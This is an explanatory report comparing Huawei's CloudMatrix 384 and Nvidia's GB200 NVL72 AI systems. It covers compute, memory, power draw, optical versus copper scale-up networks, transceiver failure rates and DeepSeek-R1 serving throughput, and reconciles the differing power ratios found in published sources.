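# Huawei CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia GB200 NVL72: compute, memory and power compared

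## The two systems and what the 2025 comparison found

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 are large computers for training and running AI models. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the two in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that the Huawei machine has more total computing power and memory, but draws about four times as much electricity and does less work per watt. They argued that the higher power use matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips.

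US export controls bar the sale of the Nvidia machine to Chinese companies. They also keep Huawei from using the most advanced chip factories, so its chips are weaker, and it compensates by using many more of them. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, an early Tom's Hardware report on the comparison, calls this strategy "brute force".

### The machines

Huawei's machine fills 16 racks, the tall cabinets of a data centre. Twelve of them hold 32 AI chips each, 384 in total, and the other four hold the switches that connect the chips. Each chip is an Ascend 910C. What people usually call a chip is strictly a package, which contains one or more dies (single pieces of silicon) and their memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, describes a package with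 two identical compute dies that share eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory chips right beside the processor, so data can move in and out quickly. Eight packages and four ordinary processors (CPUs) make up a node, and four nodes fill a compute rack, so the whole machine has 48 nodes and 192 CPUs.

The product has two names, which causes some confusion. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's own conference, Xu (2025) called the hardware the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and the cloud service that Huawei runs on it CloudMatrix384. By September 2025, six months after launch, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the machines for over 20 customers.

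The GB200 NVL72 fits in one rack. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a page of the user guide for its own version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell chips and two CPUs, and nine switch trays. That comes to 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. Each Blackwell chip, like the 910C, is a package of two dies. Liquid cools the processors, and copper cables at the back of the rack carry the traffic between them.

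Each machine has a fast scale-up network, which lets a group of chips work almost as a single machine, and a slower scale-out network, which joins such groups into larger clusters. The group of chips that the scale-up network connects is called the scale-up domain, and it has 384 chips in Huawei's system and 72 in Nvidia's. Nvidia can use copper for its scale-up network because all 72 chips sit in one rack. Huawei's system needs optical fibre because it spans 16 racks and, according to Xu, copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. An optical transceiver at each end of a fibre link turns electrical signals into light and back.

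Patel and colleagues compare one scale-up domain with another. Everything in their system table follows from that choice.

### The figures

The 2025 comparison gives computing power in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to train AI models. The unit is the TFLOPS, a trillion arithmetic operations a second, or the PFLOPS, which is a thousand times larger. The figures are "dense", meaning that they leave out a doubling that chipmakers claim for data with many zeros. Nvidia's specification page lists 360 PFLOPS in BF16 for its rack, but that includes the doubling, so the dense figure is 180 PFLOPS.

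Tom's Hardware reproduced the following SemiAnalysis figures for the individual chips. Capacity is how much data the memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that data. The network figures are for traffic in one direction.

| Per chip | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia Blackwell (in GB200) | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 dense compute | 780 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.3 |
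| HBM capacity | 128 GB | 192 GB | 0.7 |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 2,800 Gb/s | 7,200 Gb/s | 0.4 |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 1.0 |

Chip for chip, then, Huawei is far behind on compute and clearly behind on memory. The system totals are these figures multiplied by the number of chips:

- Huawei: 384 × 780 TFLOPS = 299,520 TFLOPS, or about 300 PFLOPS
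- Nvidia: 72 × 2,500 TFLOPS = 180,000 TFLOPS, or 180 PFLOPS

Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's, each with 0.31 times the compute, so its total compute is about 1.7 times Nvidia's (5.3 × 0.31). The same multiplication gives the memory and network rows of the system table. Tom's Hardware's running text mistakenly gives Huawei's total compute as "166% higher" instead of 66% higher.

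| Per system | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the scale-up domain | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| BF16 dense compute | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 1,075,200 Gb/s | 518,400 Gb/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 153,600 Gb/s | 28,800 Gb/s | 5.3 |
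| All-in system power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per unit of compute | 1.87 W per TFLOPS | 0.81 W per TFLOPS | 2.3 |
| Power per unit of memory bandwidth | 455 W per TB/s | 252 W per TB/s | 1.8 |
| Power per unit of memory capacity | 11.4 kW per TB | 10.5 kW per TB | 1.1 |

All-in system power is the power for the whole system, host processors and networking included, and not only for the AI chips. Dividing it by the compute gives the power per unit of compute, in watts per TFLOPS. Lower is better here, because the measure is the inverse of the more familiar performance per watt:

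- Huawei: 559,000 W ÷ 299,520 TFLOPS = 1.87 W per TFLOPS
- Nvidia: 145,000 W ÷ 180,000 TFLOPS = 0.81 W per TFLOPS
- Ratio: 1.87 ÷ 0.81 = 2.3

Including its share of the rest of the system's power, a Huawei chip draws about 1.5 kW and an Nvidia chip about 2.0 kW. The Huawei chip delivers less than a third of the compute on nearly three quarters of the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of compute. The two systems draw almost the same power per terabyte of HBM, so a job that mainly needs memory capacity has a much smaller power penalty on Huawei's hardware than the compute figure suggests.

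The compute and memory figures are fairly close to what the two companies have published. Xu put the Huawei machine at "up to 300 PFLOPS". For a rougher check, Zuo and colleagues report that each chip handles 6,688 tokens (pieces of text) a second while reading users' prompts, or 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOPS of capacity. This implies about 1,500 TFLOPS per chip for 8-bit whole numbers. If the chip runs BF16 at half that rate, as AI chips commonly do, its BF16 compute is about 750 TFLOPS and the system's is about 289 PFLOPS. That is 4% below SemiAnalysis's figure and would raise the power ratio from 2.3 to 2.4. Nvidia lists 13.4 TB of memory for its rack, slightly less than the 13.8 TB in the table, which would give Huawei 3.7 times Nvidia's capacity instead of 3.6.

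These are all peak figures. Real workloads use only part of the peak, and this share, called utilisation, can differ between machines and between jobs on the same machine.

### Why several power ratios circulate

The comparison's main result appears in at least three versions. Early coverage, including that of Tom's Hardware, says the Huawei machine draws 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's and uses 2.3 times as much per unit of compute. In the current article, Patel and colleagues put these figures at 4.1 and 2.5, but their subtitle gives 2.6. The compute and memory comparisons are the same in the early coverage and the current article, so the difference must come from a power figure.

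All four power ratios in the article's text (4.1 for the total, 2.5 per unit of compute, 1.9 per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 per unit of memory capacity) come out right if the Nvidia rack draws about 135 kW instead of 145. They also come out right if the Nvidia rack stays at 145 kW and the Huawei system draws about 595 kW, so the ratios alone do not show which system's power figure is off. The first explanation is more likely because it fits a later SemiAnalysis figure. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a SemiAnalysis page of hardware data, lists all-in power of 1.87 kW per chip, which is about 135 kW for 72 chips. Huawei's 1.87 W per TFLOPS is a different quantity, and the match is a coincidence. The 2.6 in the subtitle would require an Nvidia rack of about 129 kW and may be left over from another version of the estimate.

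Other figures for the Nvidia rack are lower still. Nvidia's user guide puts the rack's consumption at approximately 120 kW. *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), also gives 120 kW, or 123.6 kW including losses from converting the building's alternating current to direct current. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* reported 132 kW for the NVL72, citing the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* instead gives 132 kW for a related product, the NVL36x2, which spreads the 72 chips over two racks, needs twice as many switch chips and draws about 10 kW more than the NVL72.

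The table below keeps Huawei's system at 559 kW and 300 PFLOPS and changes only the power of the Nvidia rack.

| Power of the Nvidia rack | Origin of the figure | Huawei's total power as a multiple | Huawei's power per unit of compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 kW | SemiAnalysis table in Tom's Hardware | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 135 kW | 72 × the per-chip figure from SemiAnalysis | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 132 kW | Kuo, in TweakTown | 4.2 | 2.5 |
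| 120 kW | User guide from Nvidia | 4.7 | 2.8 |

The last row is not quite a fair comparison, because Nvidia's 120 kW is for the rack, whereas SemiAnalysis's all-in figure per chip also includes a share of the cooling. The 2.8 is therefore better treated as the top of the range than as a correction to the other ratios. Across that range, Huawei needs two to three times as much power as Nvidia for the same peak compute, and using 2.3, 2.5 or 2.6 doesn't change any argument about the two machines.

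### Where the 559 kilowatts comes from

The Huawei side of the ratio is less certain than the Nvidia side. The 559 kW figure appears to be SemiAnalysis's own estimate. Tom's Hardware took the figure from SemiAnalysis, which sells the itemised power budget behind it to subscribers.

Some outlets have since credited the number to Huawei, though it may well have come from SemiAnalysis's April estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 server as an alternative to Nvidia's AI infrastructure* (2025), written when Huawei first showed the machine to the public in July 2025, cites the company for a power consumption of 559 "kilowatts per hour". (A kilowatt is already a rate, so "per hour" is a mistake.) The article points to no Huawei document, and the number matches the April table to the kilowatt. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System*, a post on the blog of an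 engineers' society, reports that staff at Huawei's booth declined to talk about the system and that a spokesperson did not answer questions. The same post quotes Huawei as citing "early reports" for the 300 PFLOPS and the memory ratios, which SemiAnalysis had published in April.

Xu gave no power figure when he stated the machine's compute two months later. In June 2026, China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026), a translation of an article from the Chinese platform WeChat, noted that Huawei had still not disclosed the power consumption and estimated it at 350 to 500 kW. With the Nvidia rack at 145 kW, that would lower the power per unit of compute to between 1.4 and 2.1 times Nvidia's. The source is weak because it shows no working for the estimate and presents speeds that Zuo and colleagues measured on one AI model, DeepSeek-R1, as results for a later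 one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Still, the true figure could be lower than 559 kW.

Huawei does publish a power rating for the machine's successor. Its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* put a cabinet of 64 chips at about 100 kW, or roughly 1.6 kW per chip. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 559 kW for the CloudMatrix 384 works out to about 1.5 kW per chip. The similarity suggests that the estimate is plausible, but it is weak support because the two machines use different chips and the Atlas cabinet figure excludes any separate switch cabinets.

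Patel and colleagues conclude from the system totals that Huawei's system design has made up for its weaker chips. They consider Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in its scale-up network. The opposing view is that comparing whole systems hides the gap between the chips, because the CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips in 16 racks while the NVL72 has 72 in one.

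## How the optical network joins 384 chips, and what it costs

The claim that Huawei is a generation ahead rests on its scale-up network. An Nvidia chip can send 7,200 Gb/s to the other chips in its rack, but only 400 Gb/s, an eighteenth as much, to the next rack over the scale-out network. A Huawei chip has less bandwidth within its rack, 2,800 Gb/s, but keeps that speed across 384 chips in 16 racks. Patel and colleagues also argue that such a network suits China, which makes its own networking equipment. Optics also let designers spread chips over more racks. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis survey, describes packing 72 chips into one rack as a severe problem of power delivery, cooling and manufacture that suppliers were still struggling with.

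The case against Huawei's optical network is that Nvidia tried the same idea and dropped it. In 2022 Nvidia announced the DGX H100 NVL256, or "Ranger", which joined 256 chips through optical transceivers and two tiers of switches. It never went into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was "prohibitively expensive, power hungry, and unreliable". Two years later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the NVL72, which used copper cables instead. In *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, Patel and Nishball (2024) quote Huang as saying that optics would have used 20 kW per rack for the transceivers and their supporting chips alone, and that copper freed this power for computation. On this view, Huawei runs fibre between 16 racks only because its chips are too weak to fit the same compute into one or two.

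### The path of a message

Huawei calls its scale-up network the Unified Bus. Zuo and colleagues describe two tiers of switches. The first tier has seven switch chips on each node's board. The second has 112 switch chips in the four switch racks, divided into seven groups of 16 called sub-planes. Each switch chip on a board belongs to one sub-plane and links to all 16 second-tier chips in it.

A message from one AI chip to another travels like this:

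1. The sending chip passes the data to one of the seven switch chips on its own board. If the receiving chip is on the same board, the switch chip delivers the data and the journey ends.
2. Otherwise the switch chip sends the data over fibre to one of the 16 second-tier switch chips in its sub-plane.
3. That second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each node, so it can send the data straight down to the right node.
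4. The switch chip for the same sub-plane on the receiving board hands the data to its destination.

Every message between nodes therefore crosses three switch chips, even if the two nodes share a rack. The number of links between the tiers comes out the same from either end:

- From the nodes: 48 nodes × 7 switch chips × 16 links = 5,376
- From the switch racks: 112 switch chips × 48 ports = 5,376

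The network is "non-blocking", meaning the links leaving a node can carry as much traffic as the links inside it. A node's eight AI chips can send 2,800 Gb/s each, or 22,400 Gb/s in total, and its 112 uplinks of 200 Gb/s have the same total capacity. All eight chips can therefore send data to other nodes at full speed at the same time. Many data-centre networks save money by providing fewer uplinks.

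According to Huawei's own figures, reported by Zuo and colleagues, traffic between nodes loses less than 3% of the bandwidth available within a node and takes less than a microsecond longer. They call the extra delay negligible because most AI work depends more on bandwidth than on delay. That is probably right for most jobs, but tensor slicing is an exception, because several chips share a single matrix calculation and must wait for one another's results. *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a Hot Chips conference tutorial that AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia organised, gives a target of under one microsecond in total for tensor slicing. An extra delay close to a microsecond would use up nearly all of that.

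The cables between nodes are all optical, but the rest of the network is not, so the phrase "100% Optics, 0% Copper" in the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article is true only of those cables. The first-tier switch chips share a board with the AI chips, so data almost certainly travels through copper traces in the board at the start and end of every trip. Traffic among the eight chips of one node is never converted to light. SemiAnalysis's count of 14 transceivers per chip fits this, because 14 is just enough for the fibre between the two switch tiers.

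### Nvidia's copper wiring

Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, needs only one tier, so a message crosses one switch chip instead of three. The nine switch trays hold two switch chips each, and each AI chip has 18 ports of 400 Gb/s, enough to link it directly to every switch chip. The market research firm LightCounting puts the number of copper cables at 5,184. This matches 72 chips × 18 ports × 4 cables, since each port has two lanes in each direction and each lane takes a cable.

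The NVL72's copper cables are passive, with no electronics to boost the signal. The Hot Chips tutorial ranks passive copper as the cheapest and most reliable way to connect chips, but at 200 Gb/s per lane it reaches only about a metre. Patel and colleagues put the limit at two metres. This short reach limits the NVL72 to one rack. Copper cables with signal-boosting chips can reach up to five metres, but they use more than four times as much energy per bit.

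Huang's 20 kW is easy to reproduce. Each chip's 7,200 Gb/s would fill nine 800 Gb/s transceivers. Each link needs a transceiver at both ends, so 72 chips would need 1,296. At 16 W each, which is typical for that type, they would draw 20.7 kW, or about 14% of the rack's 145 kW. But copper replaces only the scale-up transceivers, and Patel and Nishball point out that the racks still need optics to connect to one another.

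### Counting the transceivers

Patel and colleagues put the number of transceivers in Huawei's system at 6,912. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia’s GB200?* splits this into 5,376 for the scale-up network and 1,536 for the scale-out network. It is a second-hand digest, and it describes the scale-up network as having a single level, which contradicts Huawei's paper. But its split of the transceivers checks out:

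- Scale-up: seven modules of 400 Gb/s carry a chip's 2,800 Gb/s out of the node, and seven more receive it at the switch rack. 14 × 384 = 5,376.
- Scale-out: each chip's 400 Gb/s passes over one link to a first switch and another to a second layer, with a module at each end of both. 4 × 384 = 1,536.

(The scale-up network has as many transceivers as links only by coincidence. Every link has two ends, but each 400 Gb/s module serves two links of 200 Gb/s.)

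Tom's Hardware gives the same total but describes the modules as 800G (800 Gb/s each). Seven such modules would carry 5,600 Gb/s, twice what the chip can send, so the 400G rating from SemiAnalysis is almost certainly right. The 800G figure may come from adding the two directions together.

The modules are not very expensive. Architects' Tech Alliance puts them at under $200 each, or less than $1.4 million for the full set. The unit price is in line with the $1,000 that Patel and colleagues assume for a module with four times the capacity.

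### How much power the optics use

Huawei uses linear pluggable optics, modules without the signal processor that cleans up the data in an ordinary transceiver. Each draws about 6.5 W, according to Architects' Tech Alliance. Figures from Patel and colleagues suggest that this is roughly right, perhaps a little high. An ordinary 800G module draws 16 to 17 W, of which the processor takes 6 to 7 W. Without the processor, it would draw about 10 W, and a module with half the capacity would draw about 5 W.

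At 6.5 W each, the 6,912 modules draw about 45 kW, which is 8% of the estimated 559 kW for the whole system. Without them, Huawei's power per unit of compute would still be 2.1 times Nvidia's, instead of 2.3 times. The table shows the same calculation for a lower and a much higher estimate.

| Assumption about the modules | Power per module | Total | Share of 559 kW | Huawei's power per unit of compute as a multiple of Nvidia's, without the modules |
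|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400G, estimated from SemiAnalysis figures | 5 W | 35 kW | 6% | 2.2 |
| 400G, from Architects' Tech Alliance | 6.5 W | 45 kW | 8% | 2.1 |
| 800G with a signal processor (worst case) | 16.5 W | 114 kW | 20% | 1.8 |

The test favors Huawei because it also removes the scale-out transceivers, some of which Nvidia's rack needs too. Adding Huang's 20 kW to the Nvidia rack, as if it also used optics, gives a multiple of 2.0. By either calculation, the transceivers explain only a small part of Huawei's disadvantage.

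None of these figures include the switch chips. Huawei's system has 448 of them, 336 on the node boards and 112 in the switch racks, while Nvidia's has 18. Huawei's total scale-up bandwidth is 2.1 times Nvidia's, and a message between nodes crosses three switch chips instead of one, so at full load Huawei's switches handle about six times as much traffic as Nvidia's. If each switch chip drew 100 W, together they would use as much power as all the transceivers. At Nvidia's efficiency, 300 PFLOPS would take about 241 kW, which is 318 kW less than Huawei's estimated total. The transceivers account for 45 kW of that gap. The switch chips are unlikely to account for the rest, because each would have to draw about 600 W. Most of the gap probably comes from the AI chips.

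### Failures

Reliability is a more serious objection to the optics than power. Training a large model runs on thousands of chips at once, and a single broken link can stop all of them. Huawei's *What Is Optical Module Channel Loss Resistance?* puts the failure rate of traditional transceivers at up to 4 per 1,000 a year, which it says causes about 60 interruptions a year in a cluster of 10,000 chips. That works out to about 1.5 transceivers per chip, whereas the CloudMatrix 384 has 18. At that rate, one machine would lose about 28 transceivers a year, and a 10,000-chip cluster of such machines would lose about 720, or two a day.

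The real rate could be higher. Patel and colleagues report that Meta measured an average of about 550,000 operating hours between failures for one type of transceiver. At that rate, about 16 of every 1,000 transceivers would fail each year, or about 110 a year in a single CloudMatrix 384. This is only a rough guide because Huawei uses a different type.

Huawei has a way to keep a damaged link running. A transceiver sends data over several parallel channels, and about 90% of failures affect only one. Huawei groups the channels in pairs and shuts down only the pair with the fault, so the link slows down instead of breaking. By Huawei's figures, this cuts the failure rate from 4 to 0.4 per 1,000, which would reduce the 720 interruptions to 72. Huawei describes the method for an Ethernet transceiver and doesn't mention the Unified Bus, so the CloudMatrix 384 may not benefit from it on all its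 links. Still, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems with the 910C chip by September 2026, so customers evidently find the failures tolerable despite the lost time.

Huawei's own engineers have published some of the best evidence against heavy use of optics. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before the SemiAnalysis article, compares two networks for about 8,000 chips. One is a Clos network, similar to the CloudMatrix 384's, in which tiers of switches give every chip the same bandwidth to every other chip. The other, also called UB-Mesh, connects neighbouring chips directly with short electrical cables and uses optics only for long distances.

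| Estimate by Liao and colleagues | Clos network | UB-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Network failures a year | 633 | 89 |
| Of which in optical cables | 574 | 1.6 |
| Average time between failures | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |

UB-Mesh needs 93% fewer optical modules than the Clos network and, in simulations, trained models at least 93% as fast. It loses little speed because most traffic is local. In one of Huawei's in-house models, about 97% of the data came from two ways of dividing the work that mainly involve nearby chips. Equal bandwidth between all chips is therefore expensive and, for training at least, often unnecessary. These are Huawei's estimates for its own design, but they also make a network it was already selling look worse. Zuo and colleagues call the CloudMatrix 384's network a precursor to UB-Mesh.

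### The networks of 2026

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, uses electrical links inside each cabinet of 64 chips and optical links between cabinets, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT168. Huawei showed a version with 1,024 chips and says the design can grow to 8,192.

In September 2026 Huawei announced a later system built around its Ascend 960 chip. It joins up to 4,096 chips, far fewer than the 15,488 that Huawei had planned for its Atlas 960 a year earlier. According to the launch report, 凤凰网科技's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026), the design rule is to use copper for short links and light for long ones. The system also replaces plug-in transceivers with near-packaged optics. In *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a story for the state news agency Xinhua, 董 and 白 (2026) explain that these optics convert the signal to light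 within a few centimetres of the chip. The electrical signal needs less power because it travels such a short distance.

According to 凤凰网科技, 5,500 of the new optical units replace 48,000 transceivers of 800 Gb/s, save more than 550 kW and double the time between failures. (TechNode gives 40,000 transceivers, but at 7.2 Tb/s per unit the higher number fits better.) The saving is plausible, since 48,000 ordinary transceivers at 16 W would draw 768 kW. The saving is also nearly as much as the estimated power of an entire CloudMatrix 384, so plug-in optics would have been much harder to power for 4,096 chips than for 384. The first version of the chip is due in early 2027, and until then these are Huawei's figures for a machine that no customer is running.

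Nvidia is moving toward the same mixture of copper and optics, but starting from copper. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe two planned systems: the NVL576, which joins eight racks of 72 chips, and the later NVL1152, which joins eight racks of 144. Both use co-packaged optics between racks, which convert signals to light in the same package as the switch chip. The NVL576 keeps copper inside the racks. Huang has said that the NVL1152 will be all optical, but Patel and colleagues expect it to use copper inside the racks too. They also expect Nvidia to build the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing, and report that an earlier 576-chip design with plug-in transceivers cost too much to be worth selling. Nvidia's optical scale-up network will thus reach customers in volume with the NVL1152 at the earliest, years after Huawei's. Huawei was earlier because it accepted the plug-in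 transceivers that Nvidia had rejected, though it is now replacing them.

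## Whether Huawei's lead survives other ways of measuring

Huawei has 1.7 times Nvidia's total compute only if each scale-up domain counts as one system. Critics object that this unit is arbitrary, because a data centre can run short of chips, floor space or electricity, but not of domains. By each of those measures, Nvidia leads:

| BF16 compute per | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia as a multiple of Huawei |
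|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 3.2 |
| Rack | 18.75 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 9.6 |
| Kilowatt | 0.54 PFLOPS | 1.24 PFLOPS | 2.3 |
| Scale-up domain | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 0.6 |

The comparison per rack is slightly unfair to Huawei because it includes racks that hold no AI chips. Counting only the 12 that do lowers Nvidia's advantage to 7.2 times. Huawei's racks are also easier to cool because they average 35 kW each, against 145 kW for Nvidia's.

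Power is a fairer basis. The 559 kW that SemiAnalysis estimates for one CloudMatrix 384 would run several Nvidia racks:

- Racks: 559 kW ÷ 145 kW = 3.86
- Compute: 3.86 × 180 PFLOPS = 694 PFLOPS, against Huawei's 300

Those racks would also have 53 TB of HBM against Huawei's 49 TB, so at equal power Huawei loses even its largest advantage. Two NVL72 racks have more compute than the CloudMatrix 384 and use about half as much power.

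Huawei's defenders can reply that the scale-up domain is the natural unit of comparison, because extra racks do not give Nvidia a larger one. The 3.86 racks hold about 278 chips in separate groups of 72, connected only by the slower scale-out network. A job that needs 200 chips to exchange data at full speed can do so on one CloudMatrix 384, but not on any number of NVL72 racks.

### Which models gain from a larger domain

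The reply matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the leading open models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, the model in Huawei's main tests, chooses eight of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

To produce text, chips must repeatedly read the experts' parameters from memory. If the experts are spread over more chips, each chip has fewer parameters to read and can use them for more tokens at a time. But the chips must then communicate in every layer that has experts, because tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results travel back.

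Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 320 dies, or 160 chips, so that each die held exactly one. No die then had to work through several experts in turn, which shortened the wait for each token. (The dies beyond 256 leave room for duplicates of busy experts and for a shared expert that every token uses.)

There is good evidence that a domain of 72 chips outperforms one of eight. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested a newer DeepSeek model on several Nvidia systems. The GB200 NVL72 performed up to five times better than Blackwell chips in groups of eight. Shan et al. attribute the advantage of Nvidia's rack-scale systems mainly to the larger domain, which keeps expert traffic off the slower scale-out network. The GB200 set-up also used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, so domain size may not explain the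 whole difference.

There is less evidence for the benefit of going from 72 chips to 384. DeepSeek served its own model with the experts spread over 144 Nvidia H800 chips, in groups of eight connected by a scale-out network. According to Zuo and colleagues, each chip produced 1,850 tokens a second, only 5% fewer than Huawei's 1,943. The H800 has about a third more 8-bit compute than the 910C, but the result shows that experts can be spread far beyond one group of directly linked chips.

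Huawei also needs more chips to provide the same compute, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. The 160 chips that held the experts have a combined 125 PFLOPS of BF16 compute and 512 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 72 GPUs in one NVL72 have 180 PFLOPS and 576 TB/s. The 160 chips do have more memory, with 20.5 TB against 13.8 TB.

Still, the fast network reduces waiting. Zuo and colleagues tried processing two batches at once, so that one could compute while the other communicated. This raised output by only 6 to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers reported a 35% gain from the same technique when using their model-serving program on Nvidia H100 clusters. Huawei's smaller gain suggests that there was less waiting to begin with. But those H100s had domains of eight chips, so the comparison is weak evidence about the NVL72. In a 2026 analysis, the research group Epoch AI wrote that Huawei is arguably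 most competitive in large systems, but found too little evidence from production use to conclude that these systems make up for weaker chips.

### How the number format changes the result

Companies often run trained models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which take less memory than BF16 and allow faster calculation on chips that support them. Nvidia lists its rack at 720 PFLOPS in 8-bit formats and 1,440 PFLOPS in 4-bit. The dense figures are half as large, at 360 and 720 PFLOPS.

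Huawei's test results imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second per chip, or 577 PFLOPS for the system (though strictly, FLOPS counts only floating-point operations). The 910C doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so the table assumes it runs 4-bit models at its 8-bit speed.

| Format | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's compute as a multiple | Huawei's power per unit of compute as a multiple |
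|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit | 577 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4-bit | 577 PFLOPS | 720 PFLOPS | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The 8-bit row compares Huawei's speed on whole numbers with Nvidia's speed on floating-point numbers. This seems fair for serving models, because Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit whole numbers and its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's official service. Comparing whole-number speed on both sides would be misleading for newer Nvidia machines. The later GB300 NVL72 keeps the 720 PFLOPS for 8-bit floating point, but Nvidia lists only 24 for 8-bit whole numbers, down from 720 on the GB200.

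Huawei loses its lead in total compute at 4 bits, a format that is no longer unusual. DeepSeek released its 2026 model, V4 Pro, with the experts' parameters in 4-bit form. Some of Nvidia's 4-bit advantage goes unused while a model is generating its answer, because speed at that stage is usually limited by memory bandwidth rather than compute.

### Speed in serving DeepSeek-R1

Huawei's best-known measurements of actual work come from the June 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues, which separates the two stages of answering a prompt. The model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of compute, then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

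The paper's headline figure of 6,688 input tokens a second per chip is a projection that assumes perfectly even work across the experts. In the normal run, each chip processed 5,655 input tokens a second.

| DeepSeek-R1, per chip | Huawei 910C | Nvidia H100 with SGLang | Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens a second, ordinary run | 5,655 | 6,288 | – |
| Input tokens a second, even or near-even load | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
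| Output tokens a second | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Input tokens a second per TFLOPS, ordinary run | 3.76 | 3.18 | – |
| Input tokens a second per TFLOPS, even or near-even load | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Output tokens a second per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

Huawei's chip was about 10% slower than the H100 but produced 17 to 19% more output per unit of peak compute. This doesn't show that Huawei can match the GB200, because the H100 and H800 belong to the generation before Blackwell. Employees of Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow wrote the paper, and they took the Nvidia figures from other publications instead of testing the chips side by side. Both systems also guess a token ahead and then check the guess, and the output figures for the 910C and the H100 are based on the assumption that 70% of the guesses are right.

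Measuring output per unit of compute also favors Huawei. Per TB/s of memory bandwidth, the H100 (about 3.35 TB/s) produced about 650 tokens a second and the 910C (3.2 TB/s) about 610, so Huawei's advantage becomes a small deficit. Output falls steeply when users want faster replies. Each Huawei chip produced 1,943 tokens a second at about 50 milliseconds per token, but only 538 at 15 milliseconds.

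Huawei has since improved on these results. A follow-up paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (August 2025), reports a peak of 2,400 output tokens a second per chip, also at about 50 milliseconds per token. It also describes a set-up that uses all 768 dies, with 288 for the experts and 480 for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Huawei's cloud service usually aims for 35 milliseconds per token, so its everyday output is probably lower than the peak. The service reads some prompts on older Ascend chips outside the CloudMatrix 384 but writes answers only on the CloudMatrix 384, which suggests that Huawei thinks the network matters more for writing answers than for reading prompts.

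A less favourable estimate from outside Huawei put the Ascend 910C at 60% of the H100's performance in inference, the running of finished models (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*). Zuo and colleagues' ordinary results correspond to about 90%. Different software could explain much of the gap.

### Energy per token

Tokens per TFLOPS don't measure electricity use, but a rough conversion is possible. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost of training a GPT-3-sized model on H100s at 54.2 cents per million tokens, at $1.42 per chip-hour. That is 1,374 seconds of one chip's time. Training on those million tokens used 2.46 million joules, so each H100 drew about 1.8 kW, including its share of the data centre's overheads.

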